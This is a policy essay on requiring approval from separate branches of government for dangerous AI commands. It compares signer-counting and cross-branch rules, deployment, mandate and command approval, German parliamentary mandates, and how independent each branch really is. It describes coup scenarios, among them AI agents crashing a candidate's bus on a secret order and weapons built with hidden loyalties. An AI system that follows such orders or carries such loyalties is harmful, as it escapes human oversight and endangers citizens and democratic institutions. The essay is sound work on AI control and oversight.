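# Requiring approval from separate branches of government for high-consequence AI commands

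## Counting signers and requiring separate institutions

Multi-party authorization requires more than one person to approve a dangerous action before it is taken. Banks use it for large payments. Some researchers now want governments to use it for artificial intelligence, so that an AI system able to fly armed drones or break into computer networks would carry out the most consequential orders only after several people had approved them.

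A rule that requires several approvals can accept them from any officials in a single pool, or it can require one from each of several institutions, such as the executive, the legislature, the courts and the military. Even when both versions require the same number of signatures, they differ considerably in how hard they are to subvert and how easily they block an order that should go through.

### Why orders to AI systems need a check of their own

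Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or stall. Stalling is often safer for them and works nearly as well. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is largely about what happens when this check disappears. Anyone who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part, and in established democracies soldiers mostly stay loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Robots and drones that replaced those soldiers could take their orders from one person. They would not have to replace every soldier, since some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army out.

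A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites South Korea in 2024 as a case where the human check worked. Some military commanders there refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which, according to the article, probably prevented something worse.

United States law supports this kind of refusal. In her dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity in *Trump v. United States*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president was immune for giving the order. It also cites the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who regards the "threat of criminal sanction for subordinates" as a very powerful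 check on executive officials, but that threat does not deter software.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article on how the law should treat AI agents, carries the hypothetical forward to 2032. The president, behind in the polls, uses an AI adviser to pass a secret order to a team of military AI agents that specialises in cyber operations. The agents look up the opposing candidate's travel plans, take over the campaign's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers still serve throughout the chain of command, but the order can bypass them.

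O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. Forethought also supports this but lists reasons it may not be enough. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A leader with good AI advice could construct a justification that the system accepts. Commanders may also be reluctant to give a machine the power to disobey them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. Human approval does not depend on a model interpreting the constitution correctly, because people can refuse an order before it reaches the machine. There is a decent case for having both safeguards.

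All of this assumes that militaries will field autonomous systems on a large scale. The United States is moving in that direction. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon needs legislation for the command and is aiming for October 2027.

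American controls on high-consequence AI systems are mostly within one branch of government. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires several senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development begins, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). These signers all work for the same department, and they approve the weapon rather than the orders it later receives.

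In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told the Pentagon to update that directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum requires military AI to be steerable and controllable and to operate within the law. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that it places accountability for AI inside the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

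The companies that supply the models are also losing their say over how they are used. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon decided in January 2026 that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. This has some merit, since a private firm able to shut down military systems is itself a danger, but it also leaves one fewer outside party that can refuse.

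### What Forethought proposes for military AI

Forethought's coup report suggests two ways to keep any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. The first preserves the ordinary hierarchy, in which junior officers each command a small group of weapons and a general who wants to move a large force has to go through them. The second allows a large force to act as a coordinated group, but only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

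The coup report's summary of candidate rules describes the approvers as "multiple high-ranking officials", a requirement a president could satisfy with a handful of loyal appointees. The report does not settle which institutions should take part or what should happen when the approvers deadlock. It acknowledges significant uncertainty about which rules would work best and presents these as preliminary. The later article by Forethought lists "multi-party authorization schemes" among ideas for autonomous weapons but adds no detail.

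Elsewhere, the report does call for oversight by separate branches. Legislative and executive bodies would both oversee military AI research inside government, and legislative committees and courts would oversee any single national AI project. Oversight is weaker than approval, because an overseer can learn of a decision and object to it but cannot stop it by refusing to sign.

The choice of approvers matters because a group can also abuse power. In discussing who should interpret ambiguous rules for AI, the report warns that powerful systems trained to defer completely to a committee could allow that committee to stage a coup. A committee of approvers poses the same risk. If any four officials can jointly command an army of drones, the rule has raised the number of plotters needed from one to four, and how much protection that gives depends on which officials can serve as approvers.

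Approval rules also don't protect against every kind of coup. The report describes four routes to a coup with military AI and proposes distributed control against only one, in which a flawed command structure lets a leader give the order directly. In the other three, a developer builds secret loyalties into the weapons, a hacker seizes them, or someone secretly manufactures a private force. The report proposes other measures against these, such as audits and multiple suppliers.

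A leader bent on seizing power might abolish the approval requirement. Forethought replies that taking decision-making authority away from other powerful actors gives them a reason to resist. This seems right, but it is much more convincing when the approvers belong to institutions with their own powers than when the leader can fire them.

### Two rules for the same twelve people

A pool of twelve signers might consist of three people each from the executive, the legislature, the judiciary and the military. A signer is someone whose approval can count towards authorizing a command, and a quorum is a set of signers whose combined approval is enough to authorize it.

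A counting rule, also known as an *m*-of-*n* rule, accepts any *m* approvals from a pool of *n* signers. With *m* set at 4, any four of the twelve will do. The number of ways to choose them is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 495.

A cross-branch rule requires approval from each of several institutions, or from a stated number of them. Suppose it asks for one signer from each of the four. It too needs only four signatures, but there are now three choices within each institution, so the number of possible foursomes is

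3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

These figures count only the smallest quorums, since adding a fifth signer to a valid group of four leaves it valid. The full set of combinations that satisfy a rule is called its access structure. Every group of four that passes the cross-branch rule also passes the counting rule, so switching to the cross-branch rule removes 414 of the 495 groups, or about 84 per cent.

| Where the four signers come from | Number of foursomes | Counting rule (4 of 12) | Cross-branch rule |
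|---|---:|---|---|
| One from each institution | 81 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Two from one institution, one each from two others | 324 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Two each from two institutions | 54 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Three from one institution, one from another | 36 | Accepts | Rejects |

The last two rows are worrying. If the president in the 2032 story controls the three executive signers, the counting rule requires only one more signature, which a friendly officer can supply. American presidents command the armed forces, so finding that officer may not be difficult. Any four of the six executive and military signers form a quorum, so there are fifteen possible quorums without a legislator or judge. Under the cross-branch rule, the order fails even if all six sign.

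A rule that only counts signatures would need ten of the twelve signers to guarantee that all four institutions have signed. Each institution has three signers, so nine signatures could come from just three institutions. The cross-branch rule gives the same guarantee with four signatures, one from each institution.

### What the cross-branch rule buys and what it costs

Computer scientists judge systems built from many unreliable machines on safety and liveness, which also apply to approval rules. A rule is safe if it authorizes no illegitimate commands, and live if it authorizes legitimate ones in time. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a rule that rejects every command is perfectly safe. Evaluating the cross-branch rule therefore means weighing the safety it adds over a plain count of signers against the liveness it loses.

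Collusion and capture are separate safety risks. In collusion, signers agree to authorize a command that the rule exists to prevent. In capture, one person or faction gains control of all of an institution's signers at once, for instance by appointing them. The cross-branch rule helps most against capture. Someone who has captured the executive holds three of the four approvals that the counting rule requires, and can get the last from any of nine people. Under the cross-branch rule, those three signers provide only one of the four approvals, and whoever controls them still has to win over a legislator, a judge and an officer.

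The cross-branch rule does less against a plotter who recruits signers one at a time. That person needs four recruits whether or not they must come from separate institutions, and the rule only narrows the choice of whom to approach. So most of the gain comes from guarding against the tendency of colleagues to be compromised together, and expressing that gain as a probability requires an assumption about how strong the tendency is. If one party already controls all four institutions, the gain may be close to nothing.

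Requiring separate institutions risks gridlock, in which a justified command is not authorized because a required approval is refused, late or unavailable. Under the four-of-twelve count, an order fails only if at least nine people withhold approval. Under the cross-branch rule, three are enough if they make up a whole institution, even if the other nine have all signed. Each institution becomes what political scientists call a veto player, someone whose agreement a decision requires. An approval might be missing because the three judges think the order unlawful, cannot be reached, or belong to a faction that wants the government to fail. A faction that captures only the judicial seats can block every order, though it cannot authorize one by itself.

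The cross-branch rule is more forgiving than a simple count if the designer has already decided that every institution must agree. A count must require ten of the twelve signers to guarantee that all four institutions take part, so it fails whenever any three signers are missing. There are 220 possible trios, and the cross-branch rule fails for only the four that include every signer from one institution. But the rule is much stricter than a count would need to be if the designer only wants several people to look at an order before it goes out.

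Designers can also adjust the internal threshold, the number of signers within an institution who must approve for it to count as approving. The example sets it at one. Raising it to two of three means a plotter needs eight signatures instead of four, but two absent signers in the same institution can then block an order.

The harm from blocking an order depends on the order. The rule is meant to produce deadlock when the command is to turn drones on the legislature, but delaying a response to an incoming attack could be disastrous. Forethought's later article acknowledges that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to a foreign rival, and that the most valuable safeguards are those that reduce capability only a little.

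## Deciding what the branches must approve

A designer has to decide what needs approval before choosing who will approve it. Several institutions could approve the deployment of an AI system, meaning the decision to put it into service at all. They could approve a mandate, which permits the system's use for a stated task and area until a stated date. Or they could approve single commands. A command here is an instruction from a person, such as an order sending a drone swarm to a city, and doesn't include the choices the software makes while carrying it out.

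| What the branches approve | How often | Time available | Who can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Once per system, and again for major changes | Months | A full legislature |
| Mandate | Once per mission, then at each renewal | Days to weeks | A full legislature that is willing to rearrange its calendar |
| Command | From a few a year to thousands a day, depending on which commands count | Hours at best, seconds in combat | A few named people on call |

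The times for mandates are based on German practice, and the others are rough estimates. A court can keep up with single requests if a judge is on call, since judges already approve surveillance warrants case by case. A legislature could keep up only through a few delegates, and legal opinion is divided on whether the US Constitution would let them approve requests.

### Approving the system

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2032 hypothetical, sets out a detailed scheme for approving deployments in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). The paper starts from the premise that building a government AI system involves too many design choices for Congress to set rules for all of them in advance. Training the system to obey the law doesn't solve this problem, since exploiting a loophole is legal. But judging a particular system is much easier than specifying a good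 one beforehand.

The Senate already confirms only the most senior officials in the executive branch, because confirming everyone would leave it little time for anything else. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as who runs the department.

Under the scheme, Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit AI in them by default. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions, where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and remedies after the fact are limited. Many agencies could be entirely exempt from the ban. Federal employees who wilfully broke it, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

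Congress then approves some classes of AI in advance. One candidate is narrow AI, which O'Keefe thinks is unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. Another exemption covers testing and development, because the executive needs to build a system before it can propose a well-specified one. O'Keefe recognises that officials might stretch the word "testing" but considers this a manageable drafting problem. It may be harder for drones, since a field trial over a real crowd looks a lot like an operation.

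For everything else, the executive must seek approval. It develops a prototype with a generous budget from Congress, consulting the relevant committees about which tests to run, and then submits a report. The report describes the AI models and their safeguards, gives the test results, and specifies who may operate the system, for what purposes, and which later modifications would be allowed.

Congress can amend the proposal. It might shorten the list of users, require regular reports, add an expiry date, or provide that breaching any safeguard voids the whole approval. It could approve security fixes in advance while forbidding adaptation to riskier uses, or start with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grows. The amended proposal becomes law like any other bill, when the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The ban still applies to every system that Congress hasn't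 approved.

This is a cross-branch rule with two branches. The House, the Senate and normally the president must all agree, while judges and military officers have no vote. Once an approval is law, withdrawing it takes another law, which the president can veto. Congress therefore has most of its leverage before the first vote and regains it only when the approval expires. O'Keefe recommends liberal use of expiry dates in particularly risky cases, but on this reasoning they belong in nearly every approval.

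Members of Congress would need help to judge all this. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with a permanent staff of technical experts, divided into majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff. The partisan split is meant to give each party advice it trusts. The majority party would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. Staff could run their own evaluations but would rely heavily on tests by the executive and third parties, so they would have to be able to find flaws in those tests. They would also have security clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems.

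One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and polarised, so giving it this job could cripple the government's ability to use AI. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable but replies that an AI transformation of the executive branch would almost certainly go badly without more aggressive congressional oversight. Detailed control also has precedents. Early Congresses specified troop numbers and daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. O'Keefe concedes that the new office is unlikely to make Congress more active by itself.

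That is a decent argument that somebody has to do the job, but it isn't much evidence that Congress can. The default ban makes gridlock less dangerous. If Congress fails to act, the government goes without a capability, but no unapproved system runs. Congress could also put approvals in the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought notes have to pass and are easier to add provisions to. However, a provision deep inside a huge bill may get little scrutiny.

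Another reason to intervene at this stage comes from ARI, an American AI policy group, which argued in 2026 that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military system is fielded. It wants AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. If a drone system cannot verify who sent an order, later approvals of missions or commands may achieve very little.

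### Approving the mission

Germany has used mandates for its armed forces for decades. Its constitutional court ruled in 1994 that sending armed forces abroad generally requires prior approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Bundestag (2005) set out the procedure in the Parliamentary Participation Act. (Ireland also makes larger deployments depend on a parliamentary vote.)

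The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, which is the opposite of O'Keefe's scheme. The Bundestag also can't order a deployment itself. According to the legal study *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, the government or the defence minister is responsible for operational details. So the Bundestag approves the mandate, and the executive issues the commands under it.

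A current example is the mission in Iraq, which the Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government, asked to extend in *Fortsetzung des Einsatzes bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2025). The request lists the permitted tasks, from training Iraqi forces to refuelling aircraft. It caps the force at 500 soldiers, estimates the cost at about 109 million euros and ends the mandate on 31 January 2027 at the latest.

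The Act sets no maximum duration, but approval for 12 to 14 months has become standard practice (Wagner 2017, *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions*). If the government asks for an extension, the old mandate continues until two sitting days after members receive the request, so a short delay doesn't leave the troops without authorization. The Bundestag can also revoke its approval at any time and, unlike Congress under O'Keefe's scheme, doesn't need the executive's signature.

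Parliament has been fairly quick. The Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015), a review of how the Act was working, found that members dealt with 93 of 96 debated requests within two sitting weeks (weeks when parliament meets), including 21 within one. From request to decision, 56 of 100 requests took at most 16 calendar days, and 92 took at most 30.

The Bundestag can approve a new mission faster than a routine extension. On 16 February 2024, the German government asked it to approve joining a European naval operation protecting ships in the Red Sea (Bundesregierung, *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte*, 2024). The Bundestag granted the mandate a week later, on 23 February, according to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The Iraq extension took seven weeks, from 10 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, when Rudaw's *Germany's Bundestag approves one-year extension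 of military mandate in Iraq* (2026) reported the vote.

Even so, the procedure deters some small missions. The government told the Bundestag commission that it had dropped a few rather than seek a full vote. The Act has a fast track for small missions, under which approval is automatic unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members demand a debate within seven days. By 2015 only four requests had used it, all of them extensions, because the government expected that somebody would usually demand a debate. A designer who adds a fast track to an AI mandate should expect opposition parties to refuse it, since staying silent counts as agreeing.

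The Bundestag approved all 138 requests the government made between the 1994 ruling and May 2015. In a parliamentary system the government usually has a majority, so it can expect to win, and it may not ask when it expects to lose. Germany's record is therefore good evidence that a whole legislature can approve missions within weeks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a leader from its majority party.

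### When there is no time to ask

The German government can send troops without prior approval when danger is imminent, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. It has to inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and request approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the operation has to end. (An attack on Germany itself falls under a separate procedure. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), a briefing from parliament's research service, explains that declaring a "state of defence" also authorises deployments.)

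In February 2011, as Libya fell into civil war, two German military aircraft with armed soldiers aboard flew 132 people out of the town of Nafurah. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before, but the government never asked parliament to vote, maintaining that the flight was humanitarian. The Greens took the government to court.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) held that the evacuation was the kind of deployment that needs parliamentary approval, whatever its purpose. It also held that judges can fully review whether the danger was imminent, without deferring to the government. But the Greens lost because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could have voted, which left nothing to approve or recall. The government owed parliament only a prompt and detailed account, normally in writing.

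This is a sensible result for troops, because most deployments last for months and few will end before the legislature can vote. But AI systems could make short operations normal. A cyberattack or drone raid might begin and finish within an hour, and under the German rule the legislature would then receive only a report each time. A court could still find afterwards that there had been no emergency, which is some deterrent, but only if the court still functions and the people who gave the order still answer to it.

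### One drone swarm, approved three ways

Suppose the US Army wants a swarm of 1,000 drones to search for disaster survivors and guard federal buildings at home. One hundred of the drones can carry weapons, and one officer can direct the whole swarm from a single console. The German Act is not a direct legal guide here because it covers deployments abroad. The Bundeswehr's *Article 87 a (4) of the Basic Law* describes the separate provision for domestic emergencies, which lets the government use troops to support the police against grave threats to the state. An approval for the swarm can still borrow the form of a mandate under the Act.

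Under a rule that covers only deployment, Congress might approve the drone swarm after a year of testing for disaster relief and the protection of federal property, with a list of permitted operators and a report every three months. Then, on the day Congress meets to count the electoral votes, the president orders all 1,000 drones to surround the Capitol and let nobody in. The Capitol is federal property, the officer operating the drones is on the list, and the software is the version Congress examined. The president's lawyers can say the approval covers the order, and the next report isn't due for two months.

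Congress could have forbidden this order in the statute. It would probably think of this one, but is less likely to think of them all, which is O'Keefe's own reason for not relying on rules written in advance. A good inspection of the software might not help either, because the swarm may be working exactly as designed.

The branches could also be required to approve a mandate that limits each deployment. After a hurricane in Louisiana, for example, Congress might approve 300 unarmed drones over six parishes for 30 days. Sending those drones to Washington to lock Congress out would then need a new vote from Congress. This is a large improvement, but it leaves two gaps. Inside the six parishes, an officer could stop using the drones to look for survivors and start using them to follow the organisers of a protest about the relief effort. The president could also claim imminent danger, invoke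 the emergency exception and have the drones surround the Capitol in 20 minutes, leaving Congress nowhere to meet to use its power to recall them.

An emergency exception for AI therefore has to be narrower than Germany's. It could cover unarmed rescue and defence against an attack already under way, but exclude any order directed at the places where the approving institutions work. Without some such exclusion, orders given in a fast-moving coup would qualify for the exception.

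Finally, suppose that every command needs approval from all four branches in the earlier example. During the hurricane, the officer redirects the swarm every ten minutes as new reports come in, which makes 144 commands a day. If the institutions review each one at the same time and take five minutes, the drones spend half of every interval waiting. Each institution also spends

144 × 5 = 720 minutes,

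or 12 hours a day, approving searches. Over 30 days it would handle 4,320 requests, almost all of them harmless. If each of the 300 drones needed its own approval, the figure would be 43,200 a day.

If the branches had to approve every order, either the rescue would stall or the signers would stop reading what they signed. I think the second is more likely and would be worse for safety, because they would sign the one order that mattered without reading it. ARI warns that this can happen to soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons, where short decision times and excessive trust in the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It proposes guaranteeing a human at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. No legislature or court could take part in a decision that short.

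A workable scheme would use all three levels. Congress would approve the swarm's design and then each mission, and several branches would have to approve a command only if it was on a short list of dangerous ones. The Louisiana mission might never require a command on that list.

### Which commands justify the cost

A command is a stronger candidate for the list if nobody can undo its effects. Killing people is clearly irreversible, but an order can also be irreversible because it disables whoever would have reversed it. For example, surrounding the Capitol for an afternoon might decide who is president, even though it does no physical damage. Irreversibility is close to O'Keefe's test of limited remedies after the fact, but it can't be the only test, because shooting down an incoming missile is also irreversible and it would be absurd to wait for a judge to approve it.

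Use against the domestic population is probably the most useful criterion for requiring approval. A would-be autocrat most needs obedient machines for this purpose, and foreign competition gives the weakest reason to hurry. Forethought likewise wants rules that make autonomous weapons harder to turn on domestic opposition, and suggests geofencing, which restricts where a system can operate. For a cyber operation, location should mean where the affected people and computers are. Location alone is too broad a criterion, though, because it would also require approval for every domestic rescue flight.

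The amount of force under one person's control matters because a small force can rarely hold a capital. German mandates already cap the number of soldiers, but 500 soldiers might operate 50,000 drones. An AI mandate would have to cap the number of machines or, better, their capabilities. The cap would also have to include the force already under a person's orders, since otherwise a general could assemble an army through 20 requests for 50 drones each.

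One argument against any size threshold is that a limited action can grow into a war, which is why the Federal Constitutional Court refused to exempt minor deployments from parliamentary approval. A parliament can vote on every mission when a country has several a year, but applying the same rule to commands would bring back the 4,320 approvals.

Combining the criteria avoids most of the false alarms. Several branches might have to approve a domestic command if it is irreversible or gives one person control of a large force, while operations abroad would need only a mandate. The order to surround the Capitol meets both criteria. So does arming the 100 drones over an American city, if arming them counts as irreversible because of what could follow within seconds. Redirecting a search meets neither. In the 2032 story, the order to crash a candidate's bus qualifies because it is irreversible,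 but a threshold based on size alone would miss it because it involves only a small team of AI agents. A force sent abroad would come under the domestic rule as soon as someone ordered it home.

The list of commands that need approval should rely on facts that someone other than the commander can check, such as the location, whether the weapons are armed and how many machines the commander already controls. A criterion like "threat to the constitutional order" would let the executive decide whether its own command needed approval. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected that arrangement for troop deployments, ruling that the need for a parliamentary vote can't depend on the government's political or military assessment.

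## Choosing the institutions and testing their independence

Once a command is on the list, people who don't answer to the commander have to judge it. The example of twelve signers depends on the executive, legislature, judiciary and military each deciding independently, but they may not. If the legislature's signer is a close ally of the president and the military's signer could be relieved of command for refusing, an order with four approvals may reflect only one person's decision.

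### Why branches check each other, and when they don't

James Madison's Federalist 51 is the classic account of how separate branches restrain one another. It was one of the essays that Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Madison doubted that written boundaries would hold by themselves. He thought each branch needed the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members needed a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants influence, for example, will defend the powers of the Senate because their own influence depends on them.

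Madison also described what would weaken that motive. He argued that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing members of another, and should depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and politicians might have to choose them. He expected permanent tenure to soon free judges from any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them.

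When an AI command needs approval from separate branches, each branch can block it by doing nothing. Giving officials a motive to block it is harder. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officials mostly lacked the motive Madison had counted on, which was to defend their own branch's power. Politicians' success depends on their parties, and voters give members of Congress little credit for defending Congress. The branches compete much as Madison hoped when different parties hold the presidency and the legislature, but when one party holds both, legislators usually have more to gain from helping the president.

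In 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that party loyalties are "sometimes more binding than law" and extend a president's control into the other branches.

Levinson and Pildes supported their case with political science. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, for example, had found that Congress gives executive agencies less discretion when the other party holds the White House. Similarly, William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005) that the party make-up of Congress affected how often presidents used major force, but they found no such effect for minor uses. The second finding is a little worrying here, because a short drone raid or a cyber operation may look minor until it's over.

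David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), the best-known evidence on the other side, found that from 1946 to 1990 Congress passed important laws and held major investigations at about the same rate whether or not one party controlled both branches. Levinson and Pildes replied that the parties of that period were loose coalitions and have since become far more uniform. None of these studies looked at officials approving a single secret order, so they are better evidence about incentives than about what a particular signer would do.

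Another answer is that parties also fight among themselves. Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars who focus on conflict between the parties underestimate the constitutional significance of conflict within them. For example, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 2021, but President Biden's Build Back Better plan still collapsed in a fight among Democrats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Such dissent is useful when a whole chamber has to vote, since a few rebels can deny the president a majority. It is less useful when one leader signs for everyone, because the rebels can't withhold the signature.

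The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) takes the more Madisonian view that members of Congress ought to protect their institution's power whoever is president, and that their failure to do so is a breakdown of the separation of powers. This is a fair standard for legislators, but a designer who relies on them to meet it is relying on something they have already failed to do.

This problem can also arise outside presidential systems. In an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues that parties and electoral systems can leave powers more or less separate in practice than the constitution makes them. On this view, a prime minister with a quarrelsome coalition may face a stronger check than a president with a loyal Congress.

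The American elections of November 2026 show how a cross-branch approval rule can become harder to satisfy without being rewritten. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that this will hamper President Trump after a largely unrestrained start to his second term. Suppose a rule had named the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader as signers. Both are Republicans, like the president, until January 2027, when Democrats will take over both posts and the president will find the rule much harder to satisfy.

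### Six questions about each pair

These arguments suggest a test for any two institutions. For each one, a designer can ask how far the other controls its signers:

1. Who appoints them?
2. Who can remove them?
3. Who pays them and funds their staff?
4. Which party controls the institution?
5. Who supplies the information on which they decide?
6. Who could physically coerce them?

Dependence can run in one direction only, so four institutions have twelve relationships to check (4 × 3). The most important are the other three institutions' relationships with the executive, which will normally be the one asking for approval. In the United States the answers look roughly like this:

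| | Congress | Federal courts | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Voters choose members | President nominates, Senate confirms | President nominates senior officers, Senate confirms |
| Removal | Voters, or two thirds of a chamber | Congress, by impeachment | President can relieve an officer of command |
| Pay | Congress sets its own | Congress, which cannot cut a sitting judge's salary | Congress funds it, but the Pentagon controls careers |
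| Party | Sometimes the president's | None formally, though presidents choose sympathetic judges | None formally, but it obeys a party politician |
| Information | Largely from the executive | Largely from the executive when it asks for approval in secret | From its own chain of command, which ends at the president |
| Coercion | Has its own police force | Relies heavily on marshals from the Justice Department | Has the weapons |

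The military does badly on independence from the president. Presidents can't easily throw an officer out of the service in peacetime, but they can remove the officer from the post that carries the authority to sign. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff well before his term ended. A president who expects an officer to refuse can replace that officer before sending the order, so that the approval comes from the replacement.

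An officer's approval still has some value. Officers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, they know what the weapons will do, and in South Korea in 2024 some of them did refuse. Replacing them also takes time and attracts attention. A designer could make it harder to get approval this way by counting only officers who had held their posts for, say, 90 days when the request arrived. But the military should probably count as part of the executive. If it counted separately, under a rule that accepts any three of the four branches, a president who commands the officers would already have two approvals and need only a friendly legislator.

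Making the military truly independent of the president would make its approval an independent check, but it would weaken elected civilians' control of the army, which is more important. Myanmar's 2008 constitution gave the military a veto over important amendments by reserving a quarter of the seats in parliament for the armed forces and requiring more than three quarters of members to approve such changes. In 2020 the military members used this veto to block proposals that would have reduced their own role, and the army seized power the following year.

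The courts do much better on removal and pay, but they are weaker on information and force. An independent judge who hears only from the executive may still approve an order because the executive's account of it is false. Forethought also describes a scenario in which a popular president plans to replace officials with AI systems that put presidential directives first, and the courts allow it under pressure. Judges may give way even without a threat of violence if they doubt that anyone would enforce a refusal. If the executive can choose which judge gets the request, it will learn who says yes, so a random draw or a fixed rota is safer.

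Relationships that don't involve the president can also weaken independence. The Senate confirms judges, and Congress funds the courts and decides how many judges sit on them. A party that holds the presidency and the Senate for a long time can therefore influence three of the four sets of signers through ordinary appointments. Courts and the military have fewer formal ties, but military judges are officers, so they shouldn't fill the judiciary's seats.

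A shared source of information can defeat the rule even when nobody controls the signers. Suppose an order to arm drones over a city arrives with an AI-written briefing about an imminent terrorist attack. If the legislator, the judge and the officer all read only that briefing, one false claim could lead all three to approve the order in good faith. The judge may also assume that Congress has checked the facts, while the legislator assumes that the judge has. The Congressional AI Research Office that O'Keefe proposes would help if its staff could see the underlying evidence. Each signer could also be required to certify something different. For example, a judge could certify that the order is legal, and a legislator could certify that it fits the approved mandate.

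Some evidence suggests that human checks on security AI are often weak in practice. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that centralized systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight, and that where human oversight existed, users' poor compliance could nullify it. The six cases were chosen deliberately, so they can't show how common these problems are. The paper calls an accountability process without meaningful enforcement a "symbolic safeguard". An approval by someone who has no means of checking the request would fit that description.

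### Who signs for the legislature

A single judge can approve a command for the courts, but a legislature is designed to include people who disagree, so what its approval means depends largely on who signs for it.

A single leader, such as the Speaker of the House, is the quickest option. Staff can reach one person at any hour and give that person a full classified briefing. But one person is easier to deceive, threaten or reward than several hundred. The leader's independence also depends entirely on the last election, the weakness Levinson and Pildes identified.

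Requiring both the majority leader and the minority leader to sign addresses that weakness. In a two-party system, at least one of them will always come from a party other than the president's, so the rule is a fairly easy way to get most of the benefit of divided government. The drawback is that the opposition leader can block an order alone, perhaps because the president's failure would help the opposition. The arrangement also works poorly in multi-party systems. After Germany's 2025 election, the largest opposition party was the far-right AfD, with which the other main parties refuse to govern. A rule requiring the signature of the largest opposition party's leader would have given the AfD a veto.

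A committee can build up expertise and keep working through a change of leader. However, the majority party normally has most of the seats, so a simple majority vote adds little independence from that party. A designer should require some votes from each side. A rule that requires a vote from any one minority member is easier to subvert than one that requires the minority leader's, because a plotter can approach whichever member is easiest to persuade. But one person's illness or stubbornness is less likely to make that rule fail.

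In the United States, the Gang of Eight would suit the task of approving high-consequence AI commands. The group consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber of Congress and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. When a covert action is especially sensitive, the president may limit notice to these eight people. They have the clearances and are balanced between the parties, but they have no vote on the action.

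A vote of the full chamber has the most democratic authority and gives rebels in the president's party a chance to affect the outcome. It is also hard to intimidate several hundred people quietly. But if the party holds together, a simple majority may be no more independent than the party's leader, and the vote can rarely stay secret. A full chamber is also too slow for commands on the short list. For those, the two leaders, each with a named deputy, or a small committee with votes from both sides would be more practical.

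### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

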